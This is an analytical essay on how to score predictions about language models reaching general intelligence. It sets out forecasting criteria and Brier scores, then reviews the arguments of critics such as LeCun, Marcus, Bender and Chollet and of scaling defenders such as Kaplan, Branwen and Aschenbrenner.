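# Predictions about language models as a path to general intelligence, checked against what happened

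## What the two sides dispute and how a prediction can be scored

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2019, researchers have argued over whether they can reach general intelligence (AGI), meaning ability at or above human level on nearly all intellectual tasks. Critics have listed things language models would never do, and defenders have predicted what larger models would achieve. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check, which requires knowing something about how developers build the models and having rules for deciding when a prediction has come true.

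### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Getting the right answers for text takes almost no extra work, because the text already contains them. The model predicts a hidden next word on a web page, the algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights, and the process repeats.

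The output is a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary. After "the cup fell off the table and", a model might give "broke" 40%, "shattered" 15% and "sang" almost nothing. To write a passage, software picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he explains that this method works for text because the list of possible words is finite, while no such list exists for the next frame of a video. Nobody can predict exactly which word comes next, but a model can assign a probability to each word on the list.

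Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of repeating this exercise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers now include images and audio in the data as well as text.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers may train the model further on example answers from experts. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward comes from human ratings. It can also come from an automatic check if the task is checkable, meaning that a program can easily mark the result right or wrong, as with code that has tests. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained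 by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This makes old predictions harder to check, because a critic who wrote "language model" in 2020 meant something that developers built rather differently from the systems of 2026.

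### The dispute

The two sides dispute whether this line of systems leads to general intelligence or whether that will take a different kind of system. LeCun holds the second view. In an April 2026 lecture, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that machines need a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A system with such a model can plan by trying out actions internally and choosing the ones that lead to its goal. LeCun expects world models to come from new designs that learn from video and other sensory data. The two sides also dispute whether training on text can produce a world model as a by-product.

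Defenders think developers already have roughly the right method. The strongest version of this view, scaling alone, is that more pretraining of the same kind is enough. A weaker version counts reinforcement learning, tools and new types of data as extensions of the same method. The two versions make different predictions, so evidence against the first may not count against the second.

Both sides have a financial stake in the answer. AMI Labs, which LeCun chairs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, and LeCun estimates that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment depend on language models.

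The disagreement is narrower than it can sound. LeCun says in the conversation with Manyika that machines will without question match humans in all domains at some point. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, reports that LeCun also conceded in Seoul that October that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, though he said robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training. The two sides therefore dispute the route, and whether the remaining gaps will close by the same means that closed the earlier ones.

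The two sides disagree about what counts as a language model. LeCun reserves "pure" for a model that produces one word after another. Some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and LeCun describes these as no longer pure language models. Most defenders would still count them as language models. If such a system plans a complicated project well, defenders see a refutation of "language models cannot plan", while critics see a different kind of system. The term ordinarily covers all of these systems, including models that developers went on to train on images, tasks and tool use, so a critic's claim about the narrow kind has to be read as applying only to that kind.

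LeCun objects to the other word, "general", because evolution shaped human intelligence for a limited set of tasks. Most people lose at chess to a $30 gadget, for example. He prefers the term "human-level AI". The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but a prediction about "general intelligence" needs a criterion for when it has been reached, and people have chosen very different ones.

### What a scorable claim contains

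A claim can be scored only if it names a system, an ability, a threshold and a deadline. "Language models cannot reason", a typical claim in this debate, is too vague to score as worded.

To be scored, a prediction must specify which systems it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two models' answers to a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning training answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model rejected a pencil and a candle before answering a coffee bean. A prediction that language models cannot solve such riddles would have been right about the first model and wrong about the second. We can suppose that the claim covers any language model in the broad sense, released to the public or not, working without human help.

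"Reason" is harder to score because no single test captures it. One reasonable stand-in is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students whose six problems require written proofs. The problems are new each year, which guards against contamination. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them, so the model may score well without working anything out.

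Adding a threshold and a deadline makes the vague sentence more specific: no language model will solve five of the six problems at an International Mathematical Olympiad, under competition conditions, before the end of 2025.

Anyone who had made that claim would have been wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six problems under competition-like conditions. Scoring the claim still takes a little judgment, because somebody has to decide whether "competition-like" is close enough. To avoid arguing about such questions afterward, careful forecasters write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true.

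A critic can fairly answer that "reason" never meant solving olympiad problems, and translating the claim into that test did lose some of its meaning. But critics should raise that objection before the result is known. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made testability the mark of a scientific theory, wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

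Popper accepted rescuing a theory after a bad result if the rescue exposed the theory to a new test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not fit Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where that planet must be. They found Neptune in 1846. Similarly, a critic of language models can reasonably reply that "the model only recombined familiar proof techniques" if the critic also names a kind of problem on which the model should therefore fail. Without such a prediction, no result could count against the critic's claim.

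Some statements about what AI "cannot" do describe its current abilities rather than predict its future ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and doing useful household work with robots. The list describes evidence from before December 2025, so a later model that manages one of these tasks would not show that the list was wrong. Critics often leave it unclear whether "cannot" means "cannot yet" or "cannot ever", and only "cannot ever" is a forecast.

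### Why "never" and "will" leave different records

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it, since the next could be black. By contrast, a single unicorn would prove "unicorns exist", but no failed search can refute it, since there is always somewhere else to look.

The claim "Language models will never do X" covers every model that anyone will ever build, so one success refutes it and no number of failures can prove it. LeCun gave a current example in an interview when he said that training on text alone will never bring AI to human level, as reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news item of 30 November. A human-level system that had also learned from images would not refute his claim, and leading developers no longer train on text alone.

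A prediction that language models will do X, with no date, can come true at any time but can never be proved wrong. If a defender wrote in 2020 that larger models would reach general intelligence but didn't say when, the prediction could not be scored as false in 2026 or even in 2060.

A simple tally of settled claims favors the defenders, even if the critics are right about most things. A critic's claim that something will "never" happen can be refuted but not conclusively confirmed, while a defender's prediction that gives no date can be confirmed but not refuted.

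A prediction can be scored if it has a deadline. In the Brown lecture, LeCun said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. His statement will be false if human-level AI arrives before about April 2031, and true otherwise. If a defender of language models names a year for human-level AI, the prediction can be scored the same way, with the outcomes reversed.

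If a critic predicts that language models will never do something, and they still can't, that is some evidence for the prediction. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that a passed test supports a theory only temporarily, because a later test may overthrow it. He also considered how severe the tests had been, which seems the right way to weigh critics' surviving claims. A critic has real evidence if well-funded laboratories have tried for years to produce an ability and failed, but very little if nobody has tried.

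### Five verdicts

With these distinctions, five verdicts cover the predictions in the debate as they stand in December 2026.

- *Came true*: the predicted event happened in time, or someone predicted that it would not happen by a certain date and the date passed without it.
- *Failed*: the deadline passed without the predicted event, or the thing someone had ruled out happened.
- *Held so far*: the claim is a "never" with no end date, and nobody has produced a counterexample. It can still fail, but it cannot be promoted to "came true".
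- *Not yet due*: the deadline lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter early. LeCun's five-year statement belongs here.
- *Cannot be scored*: no result so far would settle the claim, usually because its author left out the threshold or the date. An undated "will" stays in this group until the event happens, and then it came true.

Vagueness puts a claim in the last group only if fair readings of the claim lead to different verdicts.

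### Scoring probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no, and for them "came true" and "failed" are the wrong tools. A person who gave an event a 10% chance did not say that it would not happen. The usual measure is the Brier score. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets it out, code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

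score for one forecast = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 10% on an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The measure comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. He added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and the 0.81 above would be 1.62 on it. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on this scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The difference reflects skill in telling wet periods from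 dry ones.

Forecasters minimize their expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score they expect is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound confident raises that to 0.30.

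Slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warn against comparing Brier scores across different sets of events because of the first term, *q*(1 − *q*). A forecaster who answers 5% to each of twenty questions about unlikely breakthroughs, one of which happens, scores 0.0475, which looks excellent. Another who answers 50% to every question in a set where half come true scores 0.25. Neither has distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. A fair comparison needs either the same questions for everyone or a simple baseline to beat on each set. It also needs a fair number of questions, because someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened may have judged badly, or may have had the odds right and been unlucky.

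## Why critics expected language models to fall short, and what they predicted

The best-known critics of language models mostly gave reasons rather than probabilities, so their claims can usually be given a verdict but not a Brier score. Their reasons determine which results would count against each of them. LeCun, for instance, thinks text carries too little information about the world, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would expect language models to struggle however much information the text carried.

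### What text leaves out

LeCun rests his case partly on a piece of arithmetic. He gave it at Davos in January 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, in a session transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. Developers train a typical large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At about three bytes each, that is up to 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounded up to 10¹⁴. It is almost all the public text on the internet, and a person would need several hundred thousand years to read it. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes per second:

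16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A child takes in as much raw data in four years as a language model gets from all its training text. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun's figures have changed. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gave the child 10¹⁵ bytes and the text 2 × 10¹³, a ratio of fifty to one. At Davos, his figure for the text was five times larger because he counted two to three times as many tokens, allowed three bytes for each instead of two, and rounded up. His figure for the child was ten times smaller because he put the optic nerves at 2 megabytes per second instead of 20. An online commentary, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, compared the figure of 20 with another estimate and also got about 2.

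The same commentary objects that the amount of useful information in those bytes is probably orders of magnitude lower than the byte count. Fridman made a similar point in favor of text, that it is already highly compressed and might contain enough to build a world model. LeCun replied that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, possibly a simulated one, and that people do much of their thinking without words, as when they imagine a water bottle turned by 90 degrees. LeCun's own designs discard details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet, so he can hardly claim that every byte matters. His argument depends on text lacking some essential knowledge, which the byte count makes plausible but doesn't prove.

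At Davos LeCun also said that language models lacked four abilities he considers essential to intelligent behavior: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. In 2024 he had allowed that they might manage some of these in a very primitive way. He blamed the lack of planning on how the models generate text. He said they produce one token after another with no plan for the answer, whereas a bilingual person can work out a mathematical point before choosing a language to say it in.

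LeCun didn't think adding images would fix this. Developers convert a picture into something like tokens and feed it to the language model, which he called a hack. His group at Meta had spent about ten years trying to train systems to predict video in full detail, and he described the results as a complete failure. By comparison, a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

LeCun's list of four missing abilities described the systems of the time, but he also predicted that machines would gain them only through a different design. He later broadened the claim in *EP20* (2025), a December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, saying that synthetic data, thousands of human tutors and new kinds of reinforcement learning would not take language models to superintelligence either. This broader claim still applies to models that are no longer trained on text alone.

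Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, had raised a more radical objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, which links form to something outside language that the speaker wants to convey. Text contains only form, so if they are right, a model trained only on text would never learn meaning, however much text it was given.

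In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It handles small talk well. Even when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult she has made, it can get by with a stock compliment. But one day she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out a helpful answer.

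*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies that "understanding" covers several things. Text is obviously enough for learning how the parts of a language relate to each other, while acting in the world obviously also takes motor skills. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points to evidence that the internal representations of text models and image models are similar enough in structure that a linear transformation can turn one into the other. On this view, the statistics of text contain some implicit grounding, which weakens the claim that form carries no trace of the world, though the octopus would still need some way to tell which part of the structure stands for a coconut.

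The claim that text alone does not yield meaning cannot be scored, because the two sides have not agreed on a test for meaning. The bear story does suggest a testable prediction, that a system trained only on text should fail to give useful help in a physical situation unlike any it has read about. Bender and Koller allowed that images or other evidence of what speakers are talking about might supply some meaning, so their claim doesn't cover models trained on such evidence.

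### Statistical learning and unfamiliar cases

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus, he explains why with simple algebra. Given x = y + 2, anyone can find x for any value of y, even one very different from those they have seen. A neural network learns from examples, and Marcus thinks it does very well on cases that fall between those examples but often makes mistakes on cases outside their range.

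One of his examples is a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. Another is NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players cannot memorize the map. In a 2021 NetHack competition, a purely symbolic program beat the best neural-network entries by three to one.

Marcus applied the argument to language models as early as January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He argued that OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote fluently but could not follow a simple sequence of events. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said much the same of GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus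 and Davis had no official access to GPT-3 and relied on about 150 examples that someone ran for them. Prompts written to break a model can show that failures exist but not how common they are, and Marcus said such testing gives no more than a good hunch.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with stored knowledge, reasoning and what he calls cognitive models, which are much the same as world models. In the Nautilus essay, he also criticized scaling. Researchers had shown that larger models predict words better, but Marcus denied that predicting words measures comprehension. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades before arguably slowing, and thought the returns from scaling might already be diminishing.

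Marcus made his most specific forecast in June 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. He offered to bet that within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same architecture as GPT-3 but more data. Although the bet specified the system and the time limit, it would be easy to win, because a determined tester will find plenty of failures in a day even if a model is right 95% of the time. Marcus also exempted language models that developers combine with symbolic systems, but he didn't say whether a model that writes and runs its own programs would count.

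### Retrieving plans and checking them

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes a narrower claim about planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models retrieve approximate versions of plans from their training data and cannot work out new ones. A model can produce a convincing wedding plan because nobody checks whether the steps fit together, but a plan that someone will carry out has to deal with steps that interfere with each other.

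They give a theoretical reason and an experimental one. The theoretical reason is that a model spends the same time on every token, but some logical questions take far more work than others, so a system that answers all of them equally fast cannot be reasoning them through. In a footnote they say that step-by-step prompts, or training on worked steps, change the original task, so it is unclear how far this reason applies to models that write out long chains of reasoning. The experimental reason is that language models did much worse on planning puzzles after the researchers renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic the same.

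Kambhampati's group also tested whether a model can catch its own mistakes. They asked GPT-4 to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same color. It was bad at this and no better at judging whether a coloring was correct. Its results got worse when it criticized its own attempts, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and ended up with a wrong one. The researchers inferred that models cannot improve themselves by writing plans, criticizing them and training on the results.

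The researchers propose instead that a language model suggest plans, and that separate, reliable programs check them and send back criticisms until a plan passes. They accept training models on plans that such programs have approved. If a model trained this way could plan reliably without a checker, it would refute their claim that models cannot plan by themselves, but not their claim about self-criticism.

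### Skill and the ability to acquire it

If a person plays chess very well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the inference fails for machines. François Chollet, then at Google, observed that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical detail, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

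intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalizing to the new task / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill after the same amount of experience, the one that started with less built-in knowledge is more intelligent. So no score on a familiar task, however high, can demonstrate intelligence.

Chollet designed a test to match, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets three attempts to apply it to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The 1,000 tasks are all different and require only very basic knowledge, such as how to count to ten and that objects persist. Chollet kept 200 of the tasks private.

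In November 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to tackle ARC. He suggested program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that fits the examples. He was describing the techniques of the time, not forecasting what later ones could do. He did predict that a system that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and warned that ARC might have unintelligent shortcuts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that a test built around one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. If so, neither low nor high scores would reveal much about general intelligence.

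### Where the critics disagree

LeCun and Marcus both think language models lack a proper world model. Marcus wants to add symbols and rules, while LeCun told Manyika that a machine should search for solutions in an abstract continuous space, meaning among the numerical descriptions of a situation that a neural network has learned. Chollet's test requires no language or pictures of real objects, so a system might pass it without the sensory experience that LeCun considers necessary.

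Kambhampati and colleagues criticize excessive pessimism about language models as well as hype. They object to using the models only to translate problems into formal notation for older planning software. They think the models are a rich source of approximate knowledge about how actions change the world, as long as people check it. LeCun thinks words contain too little information for building a world model.

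Marcus and LeCun have also quarreled over who made these criticisms first. After a Wall Street Journal profile of LeCun in November 2025, Marcus wrote that he had been challenging language models since the fall of 2019 and that LeCun had dismissed this as a "rearguard action". According to Marcus, LeCun was still promoting Meta's language models as "amazing work" in November 2022, became a sharp critic only after Meta's model Galactica flopped and ChatGPT succeeded, and then repeated the earlier criticisms without credit. Marcus has a stake in the dispute, and his account doesn't fit easily with his own June 2022 essay, which mentions that LeCun challenged GPT-3 in a Facebook post not long after Marcus and Davis did. The dates don't affect whether the criticism is right, but they do affect how much testing it has survived, since researchers have had five more years to refute a "never" from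 2020 than one from 2025.

### The claims to be scored

- Chollet, November 2019: a system that solves ARC at human level will be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations.
- Bender and Koller, 2020: a system that has learned only from text cannot give useful help in a physical situation unlike any it has read about.
- Marcus in Nautilus, March 2022: making models larger improves word prediction without producing genuine comprehension, and the returns may already be diminishing.
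- Marcus, June 2022: he and Davis will find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day.
- Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024: language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, and cannot improve by criticizing their own plans.
- LeCun at Davos, January 2025: language models will not acquire physical understanding, persistent memory, reasoning or complex planning. Training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and no method will produce it within two years. Within five years nobody sensible will use language models as the central component of an AI system.
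- LeCun, in other talks and interviews: errors multiply as a model's answers grow longer, and text cannot teach a model what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table.

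## Why defenders expected scale to suffice, and what they predicted

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a language model's errors shrink in a regular way as the model grows. Other defenders of scale built on this result, arguing that if the errors kept shrinking, understanding and eventually general intelligence would follow. The measurement is much less controversial than that argument.

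### The scaling law

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters, or adjustable weights, to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting text it had not seen. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "broke", a model that gave it a 40% probability has a loss of 0.92, while a model that gave it 15% has a loss of 1.90.

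With enough data and training, the loss of a model with *N* parameters closely followed a power law:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16% reduction. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for 15 billion. At those losses, the smaller model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 10%, and the larger one about 14%.

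Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Returns diminish steeply, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. But they were predictable, so a laboratory could estimate how much a larger model would reduce the loss before paying to train it.

The researchers had no theory that explained the laws, and they expected the trends to level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two of their formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so they thought the laws would break down at or before that point. They said this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

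### What a lower loss leaves open

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't take much intelligence to predict. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an online essay about GPT-3, gives the example of a model that can't match pronouns to names and writes that Janelle ate ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet he calculates that always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People predicting English text have a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, so this is a small part of the total. Remembering whether someone in a story is alive or dead lowers the loss far less.

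A model could therefore lower its loss by learning to reason or by memorizing more facts, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth progress "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Branwen wrote that he didn't know what a model much larger than GPT-3 would learn, and knew of nobody who did.

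The skeptical LessWrong forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* reconstructs the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the premise that loss will keep falling. The post predicts that larger models still won't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that they will stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities. That forecast could be right even if loss fell steadily, so defenders needed a separate argument that getting better at predicting text would bring understanding.

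### From prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known version of that argument. In Greenberg's podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), he described a model reading a mystery novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, so the next word is a name. A reader who has followed the clues can narrow it down to two or three suspects. If a model can do the same, Sutskever argued, it must have understood something significant about the plot. He called this an intuitive argument and said "understanding" is nebulous, while anyone can measure how well a model predicts the next word.

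Sutskever went further in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people produce text because they have thoughts and feelings and live in a world that affects them, so a model has to understand the reality behind their words to predict them well enough. Bender and Koller had argued that no model could gain that understanding from text alone.

Patel suggested that a system trained to imitate people could at best match them. Sutskever disagreed. He said that if you asked a good enough model what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do, it might extrapolate the answer from what it had learned about ordinary people.

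The argument describes what an extremely good predictor would need to have learned, but it doesn't establish that training will produce one. Branwen called the reasoning "logically impeccable" but said it had always felt to him like a magic trick. Training might require more text than exists, or a network might use up its capacity on surface facts without learning to reason. The mystery novel illustrates the difficulty. The culprit's name is one word in an entire book, so a model that always gets it wrong has only a slightly higher average error. A model might also guess the culprit from the conventions of detective fiction without using the clues.

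### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen had suspected that the returns from scale were beginning to fade, but GPT-3 changed his mind. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design, and the loss kept falling on trend. GPT-3 could also pick up a task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

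Branwen explained this by calling neural networks "lazy". A network can probably memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so with limited data it memorizes. But the internet contains too many sums to memorize, so with enough data and training, the most compact way to predict the answers is to do the addition. He expected the same pressure to produce causal reasoning, logic and an understanding of people's intentions. This directly addresses Marcus's objection that networks fail outside the range of their examples. Branwen argued that sufficiently varied examples force a network to learn the rule.

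His essay defines the "strong scaling hypothesis" as the view that, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and increasingly sophisticated behavior will emerge, because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its tasks and data. He uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for DeepMind's apparent belief that researchers would have to invent the parts of a mind one by one and then enlarge each of them.

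Branwen made few checkable forecasts. He guessed from the graphs that by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters, they would solve many benchmarks like WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to.

### Whether people have proper world models

Marcus thought GPT-3's absurd mistakes showed that it had no model of the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in two posts in June 2022. In *My Bet* (2022), he gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts Marcus had used against earlier models, and it got most of them right. He predicted that a bigger but "basically no different" successor to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would likewise fix its mistakes, and he made a three-year bet with a reader on this.

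Alexander turned down the bet that Marcus then offered on GPT-4, because he too expected the model to make plenty of mistakes. He thought the real disagreement was about what those mistakes would show. In his second post on Astral Codex Ten, he compared the models' size with the brain's, which he put at 100 trillion parameters, an estimate he called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-2 was about 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned poorly, while GPT-3 was about 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He didn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized model would fail.

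Alexander also doubted that people have the tidy world models that Marcus found missing in GPT-3. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. The child had every part of the brain that adults have, so he thought she was doing what adults do, only less well. He thought adults made similar mistakes in dreams or when they weren't concentrating. He also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that all bears in snowy places are white and asked what color the bears were in snowy Novaya Zemlya. The man replied that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

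Alexander concluded that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds deeper ones as more brainpower becomes available. He counted logic and world models among the deepest, and said that even in adults they work only some of the time. He pointed out that when one part of the brain dies, another can often take over, which suggests that the parts do not start out very specialized. He also thought that the roughly five million years separating humans from chimpanzees were long enough to enlarge a brain but too short to evolve a fundamentally new design.

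One child answering about fifteen questions is weak evidence, and a ten-percentage-point gap on so few questions is only one or two answers. Similar scores can also come from very different processes. But Alexander was trying to show that the failures Marcus pointed out didn't rule out scaling, which is much easier than showing that scaling works. He put his own confidence in the theory at "close to 50-50".

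### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the trend to make a dated forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and that better algorithms added about as much again by getting the same performance from less computation.

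Over the four years to the end of 2027, those rates add up to four orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner gave a range of three to six and a best guess of about five, which fits his more ambitious figure for spending on computation. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so he expected another jump of that size to produce models that could outperform people with PhDs.

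He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it work step by step or giving it tools. The evaluator METR found that GPT-4 scored 5% on a set of tasks as a raw pretrained model, 20% after OpenAI's post-training, and nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and supporting software.

Aschenbrenner thought the largest remaining gain would come from letting models work longer on a problem. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of thought, and millions would equal months. Researchers had found that in the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more computation spent thinking would replace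 about three in pretraining.

The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the conversion from orders of magnitude to abilities. If all five orders of magnitude counted as computation in Kaplan's law, they would cut the loss by about 44%, but the law doesn't connect a cut of that size to the abilities of a PhD. For that, Aschenbrenner extrapolated from the previous jump, which he measured loosely by comparing models with schoolchildren. He acknowledged that the error bars were large and that developers were running out of internet text. Meta's Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion tokens, while one large collection of web pages contained only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. He wrote that progress from pretraining would plateau without new methods.

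### Scaling alone, or scaling with additions

That concession separates the strong claim, that scaling alone will produce general intelligence, from the weak claim, that language models will reach it with further training, tools and long working time. People often confuse the two, but if gains from pretraining stalled while gains from reinforcement learning continued, that would count against only the strong claim.

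Aschenbrenner held the weak claim, since his forecast depends on unhobbling and on a way around the data shortage. Sutskever also held it, at least by 2023. He told Patel that the existing approach would go very far but that "this exact paradigm" was probably not quite the form general intelligence would take. He also expected the data to run out one day, and thought models would need dedicated training as well as better pretraining to get good at multi-step reasoning.

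Branwen came closer to the strong claim, because he thought general intelligence would take little more than simple networks and enough computation. But he called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part" of it. He imagined a successor that learned from video and robotics as well as text and served as the core of a planning agent, trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks.

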